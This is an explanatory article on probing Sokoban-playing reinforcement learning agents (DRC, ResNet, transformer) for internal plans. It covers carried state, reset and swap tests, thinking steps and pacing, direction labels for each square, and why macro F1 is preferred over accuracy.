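# Reading plans from recurrent, convolutional and transformer agents with probes

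## Agents, activations and probes

A neural network that plays a game computes each move from thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, and some of these may carry information about moves far ahead. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations to recover such information. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, a probe might take the activations from one place in the network and predict which way the player will next push a certain box. Probes are a standard tool of interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and in recent years researchers have used them to find out whether game-playing networks plan. Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban.

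### Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of Sokoban with an 8 by 8 board, four boxes and four targets. The player has to get every box onto a target. At each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box blocks it, in which case neither the player nor the box moves. The player cannot pull boxes.

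Because the player cannot pull boxes, some mistakes are permanent. Suppose a box is in a corner, with walls above it and to its left. The player cannot push it right or down, because that would require standing where the walls are, and the walls block any push up or left. Unless the corner is a target, the level is lost. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) gives the same example. A box against a straight wall is less restricted, since it can slide along the wall, but it cannot move away from the wall until the wall ends. A push that looks like progress can therefore lose the level, even though the loss only becomes apparent many moves later.

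In Sokoban, the player sees the whole board at every step and nothing happens by chance, so the difficulty lies in ordering the pushes. The game is PSPACE-complete, and no known algorithm solves every level in time polynomial in the level's size.

Most of the levels come from Boxoban, a public collection that Guez, Mirza and colleagues released with *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Its unfiltered training set contains 900,000 levels straight from a generator. For the medium set, they kept only levels that a fairly weak trained network had failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they kept 3,332 levels that a stronger network had failed to solve. "Hard" in this literature therefore means hard for networks of this kind, and people may well rank the levels differently.

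### Training by reward

The player is a neural network, called a policy network or agent, that receives an observation of the board at each environment step and outputs a score for each possible action. The observation can be a picture, as in the work of Guez and colleagues, or a table of symbols. Bush and colleagues described each square with seven numbers, one for each thing a square can be (a wall, an empty floor square, a box on a target and so on). The number that applies is 1 and the others are 0. The observation of the whole 8 × 8 board therefore has shape 8 × 8 × 7.

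Reinforcement learning adjusts a network's weights so that it collects more reward. In Bush and colleagues' set-up, the agent lost 0.01 at each step, gained 1 for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing one off, and gained 10 for finishing the level. Training was model-free, so the agent had no built-in simulator of the game in which it could try a move and inspect the result, and no search procedure to run on one. MuZero, the usual contrast, learns a model of its environment and runs a tree search on that model to select its actions.

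The rule that changes the weights is short. Write g for the sum of rewards from the present step onward, with later rewards discounted, v for the network's own estimate of that sum, and π(a) for the probability that the network gave to the action a that it took. The weights then move in the direction

(g − v) ∇ log π(a)

so that an action which turned out better than the estimate becomes more probable, and one which turned out worse becomes less so. Nothing in this rule asks the network to predict the next board or its own later moves. There is some pressure towards foresight all the same. Guez and colleagues and Bush and colleagues both used a discount of 0.97 per step, at which a reward fifty steps away still counts for about a fifth of its value (0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). If the activations do hold information about distant moves, it got there as a by-product of training for reward.

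### Three architectures

Guez and colleagues designed the agent that later researchers have probed most, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. Its building block, the ConvLSTM, joins two older kinds of network. Like a convolutional network it keeps its activations on a grid, with a list of numbers (one per "channel") at each square, and recomputes the numbers at a square from the 3 by 3 patch around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Like an LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, it has a cell state c, which each pass partly keeps and partly overwrites:

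c_new = f ⊙ c_old + i ⊙ tanh(u),  h = o ⊙ tanh(c_new)

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, u is the proposed new content, h is the layer's output, and the gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from its inputs. A DRC(D,N) agent stacks D such layers and runs the stack N times per environment step. Each run is called a tick. A DRC(3,3) agent therefore makes nine layer passes in sequence before each move. A 3 by 3 convolution carries information only one square per pass, so each layer also receives a summary of its own previous output pooled over the entire board. In the agent of Bush and colleagues, each layer's cell state has shape 8 × 8 × 32, with 32 numbers for each square of the board. The agent keeps the cell states from one environment step to the next as carried state.

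The ResNet agent uses a grid of activations, as the DRC(3,3) agent does, but carries no memory from one move to the next. Bush and colleagues trained one with 24 residual blocks. Each block puts its input through two convolutions, adds the result to the input, and sets negative values to zero. No block changes the size of the grid, so the activations after every block again have the shape 8 × 8 × 32. Probes can read 24 of these grids, compared with three cell states in the DRC(3,3) agent. The ResNet that Guez and colleagues used as a baseline was much bigger than their DRC(3,3) agent, with 52.6 million parameters against 2.0 million, and it learned more slowly. After 20 million steps of training, the ResNet solved 14% of test levels and the DRC(3,3) agent solved 80%. After a billion steps, they solved 96% and 99% respectively. A feedforward network can therefore play Sokoban well, so it is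 a fair comparison for probing.

A transformer has no built-in grid. It takes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, the moves of a game so far, or the squares of a board, and holds one vector for each. Every layer adds two things to each vector: the output of attention, which draws on the vectors at other positions, and the output of a small network that works on one position at a time. The running sum at a token is its residual stream. For T tokens and vectors of length d, the activations after each layer have the shape T × d. Whether a row corresponds to a square of the board depends on what the tokens represent, and in a model that reads a list of moves, no row does. Even when the task uses a grid, the activations may not encode it square by square. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer trained on written-out solutions of Sudoku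 puzzles. Probes for whether a digit was present in a given row, column or block were always correct, while probes for single squares levelled off at 80% accuracy. During generation, transformers also usually keep a cache of attention data from earlier tokens, which has the same role in the framework of Anokhin and colleagues as the cell state in a ConvLSTM.

### From behaviour to activations

In their 2019 study of the DRC agent, Guez and colleagues judged planning by the agent's behaviour. They tested whether it could cope with levels it had never seen, learn from a small set of levels, and make use of extra time. For the last test, they forced trained agents to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so the network kept computing while the board stayed the same. Performance on medium levels rose by about 5%. A simpler LSTM agent without the convolutional grid showed no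 such gain.

This is what one would expect of a planner, but it is hard to rule out that the network has instead learned many rules of thumb that take a few ticks to settle. To learn more, researchers had to look inside the network. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Bush and colleagues, working concurrently, each trained a DRC(3,3) agent and fitted probes to its activations. The probes in both studies predicted where the agent would push boxes well before it did so. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later reverse-engineered part of such a network and traced the stored moves to particular channels.

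### The linear probe

Take the activations from one place in the network and write them as a vector g. In the cell state of the DRC agent, g could be the 32 numbers at one square. Choose a label with a fixed set of classes; for the Sokoban probes there are five, the four directions and NEVER. A linear probe has one weight vector w_k for each class k, and computes a score, or logit, as a dot product:

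l_k = w_k · g

The softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_j exp(l_j)

If the logits at some square were 4 for LEFT, 1 for NEVER and 0 for the other three directions, the probe would give LEFT a probability of about 0.91. To train the probe, a researcher runs the agent for many episodes, records its activations, and afterwards works out the right label for each moment. The researcher then adjusts the vectors w_k until the probe gives the right classes high probability, keeping the agent's weights frozen.

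Each w_k is a direction in activation space, and the logit measures how far g extends along it. The probe scores class j above class k exactly when (w_j − w_k) · g is positive, so it can draw only flat boundaries between classes. If such a simple probe succeeds, the agent must already encode the information in a simple form. Many researchers expect networks to do this often. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space. It is a well-supported working assumption, but nobody has shown that it holds in general.

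Small probes come in several forms. A 1x1 probe reads the activations at one square, and with 32 channels and five classes it has 160 weights. A 3x3 probe also reads the eight neighbouring squares and has 1,440 weights. Researchers apply the same weights at every square of the board, so one probe gives predictions for the whole board. The largest probe that still counts as small is a shallow network with one hidden layer between the activations and the logits. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025), which examines a transformer trained on poker, gives its form as W₁ ReLU(W₂ x), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and reports that this probe was more accurate than a linear one. However, a probe with a hidden layer can combine information that the agent never combined, so its correct predictions may be partly due to the probe's own computation.

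### What would count as planning

Older definitions of planning in reinforcement learning require an explicit model of the environment, which rules out a model-free agent from the start. Bush and colleagues loosened the requirement. They take a plan to be a sequence of possible future actions, and count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
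- these plans guide it when it acts.

The agent can predict the consequences by any method. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, suggests that the DRC agent's memory, a grid that matches the board square by square, is enough like a simulator to make these predictions.

A probe alone can address only the first condition. If it predicts future pushes from the activations much better than one could from the board, then the agent holds something like a plan at that moment. The prediction does not show whether the agent weighed that route against any other or, as Taufeeque and colleagues stress in their 2024 paper, whether it uses the information at all. They therefore call a plan "causally represented" only if a simple model can extract the future actions from the network's state and changing that state changes the actions to match. Testing the second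 requirement, which corresponds to the third condition of Bush and colleagues, requires an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations while the agent runs.

Evaluation is the condition with the weakest support. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the plan decoded by the probe first follows a tempting but impossible route, then switches to a longer one that works. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw such revisions, but they looked for a place where the network stores how good a plan is and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC(3,3) agent does not generate several plans and pick the best. A plan could improve from tick to tick whether or not the agent chooses among plans in this way.

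The choice of what to probe for also constrains later analyses. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave several automated research systems a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it plans, withholding the findings of Bush and colleagues. The best system recovered about 8 of 11 findings on average and did better on probing than on interventions. The others recovered at most a fifth. Their records suggest that they committed early to unsuitable probe targets, which hampered their later analyses of plans and interventions.

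## Establish what the agent carries from step to step

A probe can predict future pushes equally well in an agent that worked out a route ten moves ago and kept it in memory, and in one that works out the same route afresh at every move and then discards it. Taufeeque and colleagues found both cases in their 2024 study. They scored their box-push probes by F1, which combines the share of predicted pushes that are right with the share of actual pushes that the probe finds. The probes scored 86.4% on their DRC(3,3) agent and 84.5% on a ResNet agent. The comparison is loose because the first figure comes from hard levels and the second from medium ones, but the scores alone don't show that only the DRC(3,3) agent has a memory.

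A change to the activations at one step may still have an effect several steps later if the agent stores its plan, but the change is gone by the next step if the agent recomputes its plan at every step. It also makes little sense to ask how a recomputed plan develops over the course of a level.

An agent without memory computes

a_t = π(o_t)

where o_t is the observation at environment step t and a_t is the action. An agent with carried state computes

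(a_t, s_t) = f(o_t, s_{t−1})

and passes s_t on to the next step. In the first form, identical boards always lead to identical action probabilities, whatever happened before. In the second they need not.

Consistent play is poor evidence that an agent carries a plan from step to step, because the board shows the results of the agent's earlier moves. A box pushed three moves ago is still where the agent left it. A stateless agent that sees a half-finished manoeuvre may compute the same continuation at each step, which looks like sticking to a plan.

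### Four kinds of carried information

The most useful way to sort agents for probing is by how many operations they can chain together over a game, each using the result of the one before. Suppose the network has L layers.

An agent with no memory, such as the ResNet, starts from the current board at every step. The longest chain of computation from board to action is therefore L layers, no matter how many moves the agent has made.

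Some agents receive a window of the last k observations. They can infer from it, for example, which way an object is moving, but they keep no results of earlier computation. The agent processes all k observations again at each step, so the chain still has L layers, and the agent loses anything older than k steps.

A transformer's cache contains the keys and values that each layer computed at earlier tokens. Attention reads them at later tokens, so later steps can build on earlier computation. But Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) point out in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that information only flows upwards through the layers. If the model has to update some state using its previous value and a new input, the new value must sit in a higher layer than the old one. Once the state reaches the top layer, the model can't update it this way again. In a model with L layers, a chain of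 computation from an observation to an action can therefore pass through at most L layers, however long the game is.

For example, the upper layers of one language model resolved the word "bank" to "river bank", but the lower layers could not use that result at later words. The model then answered as if the bank had a cash machine.

A transformer can often work around this limit by avoiding step-by-step updates. To find out whether a string of n digits contains an odd number of ones, a recurrent network can update a single bit n times. A transformer can combine the digits in pairs in one layer, combine those results in pairs in the next, and so on, using about log₂ n layers, or ten for 1,024 digits. Mozer and colleagues cite proofs that such shortcuts exist for a whole class of problems, but add that the proofs do not show that training will find them. A model can also escape the limit by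 writing out its reasoning, because the written words carry results from the top layer back to the bottom one. A game model that reads its own past moves can pass results back in the same way, but the moves carry much less information.

The fourth kind of agent feeds a latent state back into its first layer, so each step can continue from where the previous one stopped. With one pass per step, the chain can grow to t × L layers after t steps. DRC agents are of this kind, and a DRC(3,3) agent, with nine passes per step, can build a chain of 90 passes in ten steps. Not all recurrent models work this way. State-space models pass information from one step to the next within a layer, and Mozer and colleagues note that those with linear updates are no more expressive than an ordinary transformer.

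### Ticks within a step and state across steps

The DRC agent loops in two ways, and it is easy to confuse them. Guez and colleagues write the computation for one environment step as a function applied repeatedly to the same input. For three ticks it is

s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

where i_t is the encoded observation. The three applications of f are the ticks, and the s_{t−1} in the innermost bracket is the carried state.

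Ticks multiply the computation within a step by a fixed number, but only carried state lets computation accumulate across steps without limit. An agent that ran three ticks from a blank state at every step would be stateless in the sense of the first equation, even though its code contains a loop. The same is true of looped transformers, which run their layers several times on the same input. A DRC(1,1) agent, by contrast, carries state but has no extra ticks.

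Extra ticks and extra layers can partly replace each other. Guez and colleagues compared three agents with nine layer passes per step. The DRC(9,1) agent, with nine different layers and one tick, learned more slowly at first than the DRC(3,3) agent but eventually reached a similar level. The DRC(1,9) agent, which reuses a single layer nine times, did less well. Researchers who record activations from such agents have to note the tick as well as the environment step, because the plan that a probe decodes can improve between ticks.

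### Testing for carried state

The easiest test is to read the code. It shows what the network's step function takes and returns, whether the loop that plays the game passes the returned state back in, and when it clears that state. It also shows whether the observation includes stacked frames or previous actions, which often come from the code around the environment and not from the network. A layer's name isn't enough to establish that an agent carries state. For example, Anokhin and colleagues built stateless agents out of ConvLSTM layers by holding the cell states at zero and leaving out the feedback. Reading the code can establish whether information can pass from step to step, but not whether a trained agent uses it.

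The next test resets the state at every step by replacing s_{t−1} with the blank state that starts each episode. If the action probabilities never change, the agent makes no use of its state. If the agent solves fewer levels, some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar combination of a blank state and a mid-level board rather than from the lost information, because the network received the blank state only at the start of levels during training. A milder version resets the state once, halfway through a level. If the agent recovers within a few steps, it can rebuild the information it lost from the board.

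With a transformer, the reset has to remove the earlier tokens as well as the cache. Everything in the cache is computed from the tokens, so if the model processes the whole history again, it will rebuild the same cache and give the same output.

Swapping the state partly answers the objection to resetting. The researcher replaces the current state with one from another episode at the same step number, so the values are typical of a game in progress, although they still do not match the board. If the agent then starts to push a box along the route that suited the other level, the state contains something like a plan, and the agent follows it. If the agent simply plays worse, the new state may only have disrupted the network. In a DRC agent the state is a grid that lines up with the board, so the most informative swap is probably with a level that has the same walls but different box positions.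 As a control, the researcher can swap states between two runs that reached the same board by the same moves, which should change nothing.

The last test is to repeat the first observation. The researcher overrides the agent's actions for some number of steps so that the board stays the same, then lets the agent play. A stateless agent computes the same output at each repeated step and then plays exactly as it would have without the repeats. An agent with a window changes only until copies of the observation fill the window. In a transformer, the repeated tokens allow more parallel computation but add no depth. A DRC(3,3) agent gets 54 more layer passes from six repeated observations. If it then plays better, its state must be carrying useful unfinished computation. If it does not, that proves little, since the LSTM without a grid also carries state and did not improve.

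### Taking away the state before training

Resetting a trained agent's state shows how much that agent depends on it, but not how well a similar agent could do without state. A network trained with state can spread a calculation over many steps, and its weights come to rely on earlier results carried over from the previous step. A reset removes those results and leaves only a fragment of the calculation. A network trained without state is under pressure to fit the whole calculation into a single pass and may learn a quite different method, so comparing the two requires training both.

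Anokhin and colleagues did this in September 2026, with Sokoban levels on a 10 × 10 board with four boxes. Each layer of their agents contains one or more ConvLSTM modules that work in parallel, which they call experts, and adds up the outputs. The work per step is roughly

W ≈ L × E × C(d)

where L is the number of layers, E is the number of experts per layer, and C(d) is the cost of an expert of width d. They set three budgets for W and tried various ways of spending each. All the agents made one pass per step, with no extra ticks. In the version with carried state, the experts kept their cell states and the final output went back into the first layer at the next step. In the stateless version, the cell states were zero at every step and the first layer received no feedback. The rest of the architecture and the training were the same.

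They trained each agent for 50 million environment steps, with three random seeds, and tested it on 1,000 unfiltered levels with a limit of 120 moves. The table gives the mean percentage of levels solved by the layout that earned the highest training return at each depth.

| Layers | Small budget, carried | Small budget, stateless | Medium budget, carried | Medium budget, stateless | Large budget, carried | Large budget, stateless |
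|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 3.2 | 93.2 | 3.9 | 96.2 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 91.9 | 30.5 | 96.2 | 39.0 | 98.5 | 52.9 |
| 4 | 92.7 | 59.6 | 96.7 | 68.9 | 98.7 | 78.5 |
| 8 | 86.1 | 74.6 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 95.7 | 92.0 |
| 16 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 88.7 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 93.0 |

With the small budget and one layer, the agent with carried state solved 86.0% of levels and the stateless agent solved 3.2%. A larger budget hardly helped the one-layer stateless agent, but adding layers helped. The agents with carried state did best with four layers at every budget. We would expect these results if carried state and depth are both ways to get a long chain of computation. Probes on two of the recurrent agents are consistent with this explanation, since the shallower agent's decoded plan started out less complete than the deeper agent's and caught up within a few steps.

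I would not read the 3.2% as the limit of what a one-layer stateless agent can do, though.

 

Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(1,1) agent whose state they reset at every step, and it solved around 95% of the easy levels. They do not say how long they trained it, and it may have been for much longer than 50 million steps. The two networks also differ after the ConvLSTM layer. Guez and colleagues pass the whole grid to a fully connected layer, which can combine distant squares directly. Anokhin and colleagues first pool the grid into a summary, so their one-layer stateless agent can hardly relate a box to a target on the far side of the board. An agent that carries state can move information across the board over several steps. Part of the gap between 86.0% and 3.2% is therefore probably due to how far across the board each agent can relate squares, and only part to planning.

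ConvLSTM layers contain memory machinery that is of little use to a stateless agent, so using them to compare agents with and without carried state may be unfair. Anokhin and colleagues checked this with simpler convolutional layers that have no cell state. The two versions differed only in one extra connection, which fed the previous step's final output into the first layer. The agents with carried state again needed fewer layers to reach their best performance.

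The order reverses in the bottom right of the table (large budget, sixteen layers), where the stateless agent solved 93.0% of levels and the agent with carried state solved 88.6%. Both used thirteen experts per layer with a width of 64, so the layout does not explain the difference. Three seeds is a small sample, and the results varied more with carried state (a standard deviation of 3.8 points, against 0.4 without it). But the stateless agents also earned higher returns in training in the other two layouts at this depth and budget, so the reversal is unlikely to be chance.

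A lack of capacity can hardly explain the reversal, because an agent with carried state could learn to ignore that state and would then compute the same thing as a stateless one. Training is the likelier cause. Anokhin and colleagues trained on stretches of 20 environment steps, and with sixteen layers per step the learning signal may have to travel back through as many as 320 layers. They suggest that this makes it hard to identify which earlier computations contributed to the result, but they did not test this explanation. A good solve rate is no evidence of carried state, because a deep enough stateless agent can also do very well.

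Longer training also narrows the gap on easy levels. After two billion steps, the DRC(3,3) agent of Taufeeque and colleagues solved 99.3% of unfiltered test levels and their ResNet solved 97.9%. On medium levels, the figures were 76.6% and 59.4%. The medium set is a hard test for stateless agents because it was built from levels that a DRC(1,1) agent failed to solve when its state was reset at every step.

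### Thinking time and pacing

Taufeeque and colleagues also made their DRC(3,3) agent stand still at the start of a level. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, close to the earlier result of Guez and colleagues. The benefit shrank slightly beyond sixteen steps. The effect also varies a lot between levels. On levels outside the training set, the agent solved one only after 128 thinking steps, and solved another with up to sixteen but failed it with 32 or more.

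The extra time seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes. In levels that the agent solved only with six thinking steps, without them it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the way for the other boxes. Levels that needed more thinking steps also tended to have longer solutions. However, the number of thinking steps did not correlate with the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine, so what the network does with the extra time does not seem to resemble that search.

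The agent also sometimes gains time to compute by walking in a circle and returning to where it started without touching a box, even though every step lowers its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing, and found 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. A stateless agent can't use extra time this way, because it has the same action probabilities whenever it returns to the same board. If it always takes the most probable action, it will repeat the circle forever. An agent that chooses actions this way but leaves the circle must be carrying information that is not on the board.

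Several experiments suggest that the agent paces to gain time for planning computation rather than wandering aimlessly. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. They also stopped the agent just before it began a cycle and made it stand still for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path it would have taken after the cycle for at least 30 steps. The plans decoded by a probe also improved faster during cycles than at other times.

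In a further experiment, the researchers trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more often the agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent on the two stayed roughly constant. This suggests that training rewards the delay itself.

However, some cycles are probably accidental. The agent also walks in circles after it has made a level unsolvable, when there is nothing left to plan. A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering yes, so the network may not represent pacing itself. The experiments support the view that pacing provides useful computing time, but they do not show that the agent paces because it has detected that its plan is poor.

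### When the state must also hold memory

In Sokoban the whole board is visible, so the best move depends only on the current observation. An agent with unlimited computing power would need no state. Any benefit a DRC agent gets from its state must come from earlier computation, for instance computation it did while walking along a corridor where every move was obvious.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) describes ForageWorld, a 96 × 96 grid in which an agent has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. The agent sees only the area around it. Food appears in scattered patches that run out and slowly refill, and after each death the agent starts in a new arena. The agent is a network of gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTMs but simpler. At first it makes loops out from its starting point and back, and later it travels more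 directly between patches it has already found. It tends to prefer patches it visited recently and patches that yielded more food. Agents without memory performed poorly and did not survive for long.

That result means something different from a low solve rate for a stateless agent in Sokoban. In ForageWorld, an agent without state loses the location of every food patch it cannot see, and no amount of computation at the current step can recover it. A reset removes this memory together with any plan, so a drop in performance cannot show whether the agent needed the memory or the plan. A state from another arena gives the agent a false map. Repeating the observation also works poorly, because the agent gets hungrier and the predators keep moving while it stands still.

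Probes have the same problem. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode the agent's future position from its state at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, and they take this as a strong sign of planning. They had trained the network to track its current position, but not to predict later ones. But if the state records where the good patches are and when the agent last visited them, a decoder might predict where the agent will go next before it has chosen a route.

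## Choose what to predict and label every square

How much a successful probe reveals depends on its label. For Sokoban, Bush and colleagues gave every square on the board two labels at every step, each describing what happens later at that square.

### The two direction labels

The agent approach direction of a square records how the agent will next step onto it. The box push direction records which way the agent will next push a box off it. Each label has five possible classes: UP, DOWN, LEFT, RIGHT and NEVER. To label a square s at environment step t, look through the agent's moves from step t to the end of the episode:

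- The agent approach direction is the direction of the first move that takes the agent from another square onto s, or NEVER if there is no such move.
- The box push direction is the direction of the first push that moves a box off s, or NEVER if there is no such push.

Both definitions include the move the agent is about to make at step t. If the agent is already on s, it has to leave and come back for that to count as an approach.

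Direction names here always give the direction of movement, so RIGHT means that the agent moves right into the square from the one on its left. Bush and colleagues are ambiguous about this. One of their sentences gives the class LEFT to an entry from the left, but they also write that the classes follow the agent's movement, and their figures are drawn that way. The choice of convention doesn't affect a probe's score, but mixing up the two in an intervention will steer the agent the wrong way.

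The agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto that square, so the two labels for s always agree if there is a box on s now. They can differ if s is empty, because the agent might first walk up across the square and later push a box over it to the right, which makes the approach direction UP and the push direction RIGHT.

### A five-square corridor

In an example corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, the agent starts on square 1, a box is on square 2 and the target is on square 4. The agent solves it by pushing the box right twice.

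| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the first push** | agent | box | empty | target | empty |
| Agent approach direction | NEVER | RIGHT | RIGHT | NEVER | NEVER |
| Box push direction | NEVER | RIGHT | RIGHT | NEVER | NEVER |
| **After the first push** | empty | agent | box | target | empty |
| Agent approach direction | NEVER | NEVER | RIGHT | NEVER | NEVER |
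| Box push direction | NEVER | NEVER | RIGHT | NEVER | NEVER |

Square 4 gets NEVER for both labels even though the box ends up there, because the agent stops on square 3 and never pushes the box off the target. Square 2 changes to NEVER once the agent steps onto it. After the second push, the level is solved and every label is NEVER.

The two labels match throughout because every move in this example is a push. If the box had started on square 3, the agent would first have walked to square 2. The approach direction would have been RIGHT on squares 2 and 3, but the push direction would have been RIGHT only on square 3.

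The labels leave out parts of a full plan. They don't record timing, so if the agent stood still for three steps before the first push, the labels would be the same at all three. They also don't give the order in which the agent will move different boxes, which can determine whether a level is solvable. They record only the next push at each square. Suppose the agent will push one box to the right across a square and later push another box down across the same square. The label is RIGHT until the first box has left, and then DOWN. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that their DRC(3,3) agent represents both moves at once in such cases. Some channels store the later move well in advance, and it transfers to other channels once the first box has gone. If a probe trained on the next push detected the later one, the labels would not count it as correct.

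### Labelling recorded games

A researcher can only compute the labels once the episode is over. The simplest method is to start with NEVER on every square and go through the moves from last to first. For each move, the researcher writes its direction as the approach label of the square the agent entered. If the move was a push, the researcher also writes that direction as the square's push label. Labels from earlier moves overwrite those from later moves, so the labels after processing the move at step t are correct for step t.

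These labels describe what the agent did, including its mistakes, and may differ from the best solution. Two agents on the same level can therefore produce different labels. In the corridor, an agent that never moves would give every square the label NEVER. When Bush and colleagues probed their agent at 50 points during its training, they recorded new games and trained new probes each time. Probe scores are also harder to compare between agents because the labels can differ.

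The labels also depend on how the agent picks its actions. Bush and colleagues' trained agent always took the action with the highest score. If the agent instead picks actions at random according to its probabilities, some labels depend on random choices it has not made yet, and no probe can predict those labels reliably.

The data should be split by level. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes with 106,600 steps, or about 6.8 million labelled squares at 64 squares per step, but neighbouring steps of an episode have the same walls and almost the same labels. Splitting the steps at random would therefore test the probe on boards almost identical to those it was trained on. Bush and colleagues avoided this by taking training and test levels from separate parts of Boxoban. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) describe their validation set as 20% of the timesteps from the hard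 levels. If they drew these at random, the scores may be somewhat too high, though a probe with few weights can't memorise much.

Unsolved episodes are harder to label. Bush and colleagues ended an episode when the agent solved the level or after 115 to 120 steps. In an unsolved episode, NEVER therefore means "not before the time limit". If the agent was about to push a box when time ran out, the square gets the label NEVER, and a probe that correctly read the agent's plan counts as wrong.

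Unsolved episodes are few but long. The agent failed 2.7% of unseen levels, and the average episode in the training data lasted about 36 steps. If the agent failed equally often in the training data, unsolved episodes supplied roughly 9% of the steps. The share would be much larger on harder levels. Dropping these episodes would leave only games in which the agent's plans succeeded, which would probably inflate the probe's scores. It seems better to keep them and report their scores separately.

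### Why accuracy misleads

On most boards the agent never uses most of the squares again, and wall squares are always labeled NEVER. If 90% of all labels are NEVER, a classifier that always predicts NEVER is 90% accurate without having learned anything about the agent.

For each class, F1 combines precision P (the share of predictions that are right) with recall R (the share of real cases found):

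F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the constant guess, NEVER has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2 × 0.9 × 1 / 1.9 ≈ 0.947. The classifier finds no cases of the other four classes, so each of them gets 0. Macro F1 is the plain average over the classes:

(0.947 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 ≈ 0.19

A classifier might instead identify exactly which squares the agent will use but pick the direction at random. If the four directions are equally common, its accuracy is 92.5%, barely better than before. Its F1 is 1 for NEVER and 0.25 for each direction, so its macro F1 is 0.4. Macro F1 therefore separates three cases whose accuracies all lie between 90% and 100%: no information, information about the squares alone, and full information.

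The 90% in this example is realistic. Bush and colleagues' per-class scores imply that about 90% of the box push labels and 80% of the agent approach labels were NEVER, again assuming that the directions were about equally common. They used macro F1 because of this imbalance.

The score of a constant guess also depends on the number of classes. With only two classes, one of them covering 90% of cases, the same guess would get a macro F1 of 0.947 / 2 ≈ 0.47, so macro F1 scores for labels with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable.

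### Variations on the direction labels

Bush and colleagues tested whether the directions were needed by replacing the four directional classes with a single class, AGAIN, so the probe only had to predict whether the agent would use the square. Macro F1 rose only slightly, even though a constant guess scores much higher with two classes. The agent's activations evidently encode the directions as well as which squares the agent will use.

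They also reversed the labels, predicting how the agent would next leave a square and how a box would next arrive on it. For 1x1 probes, the original approach label did moderately better than the exit label, and the original push label did slightly better than the box arrival label. This fits the rules of the game, because both original labels describe what happens at a square when the agent steps onto it.

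The agent label in the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues is an exit label, although they describe it as the same as Bush and colleagues' label. The two labels differ most on the agent's current square, where the exit label is the direction of the agent's next move, while the approach label describes how the agent later returns to that square, if it does. The two studies' scores for "agent direction" are therefore for different tasks.

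### Other things to predict

The agent's next action is the easiest alternative to define, but predicting it is not evidence of foresight, since every agent has to compute its next action to move. In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found eight channels that predict the next action almost perfectly, but not the actions after it. A researcher who probed only for the next action could find these channels and miss the plan.

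Predicting the action k steps ahead requires foresight. Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the whole cell state of a layer to predict the action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as a 1x1 probe, yet they did only a little better than probes trained on the observation. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent doesn't plan by storing a numbered list of actions, but the result shows only that it doesn't store such a list in linear form.

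An action several steps ahead is hard for a linear probe to predict, even when the agent has a plan. To find the fourth action from now, the probe would have to locate the agent, follow the planned path for three squares and read the direction there, which a linear classifier can't do. Where several planned paths meet, it would also have to determine which one the agent will take first. If the agent waits one extra step, every label shifts by one.

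The action k steps ahead is a more natural target when the goal is to forecast behaviour, however much computation the predictor does itself. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Chung, Niekum and Krueger predicted the next five actions of four kinds of Sokoban agent, including DRC and MuZero. They gave a convolutional network the current board and information from inside the agent, and compared it with a predictor that was given only states and actions. This comparison measures how much the inner information helps with forecasting, but doesn't show where the agent keeps a plan or in what form.

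Whole-board properties include how many targets are still empty, which box the agent will push next and whether it will solve the level within five moves. Labelling the next box is useful because it adds some of the order that the direction labels leave out. But a whole-board property gives only one example per step instead of 64, and the probe usually has to take the whole layer as input, so it has more weights to fit and less data.

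Taufeeque and colleagues tried several of these targets in 2024. Their probe for the next box reached an F1 of 74.2%, slightly above the 72.3% for agent directions, and the probe for the next target reached 54.3%. When they used the probes to edit the agent's activations, its behaviour followed the edit in about half of the cases with the box direction probe, but in only about one in twenty with the next-box and next-target probes. The network was the same throughout, so the choice of target greatly affected what the researchers could find.

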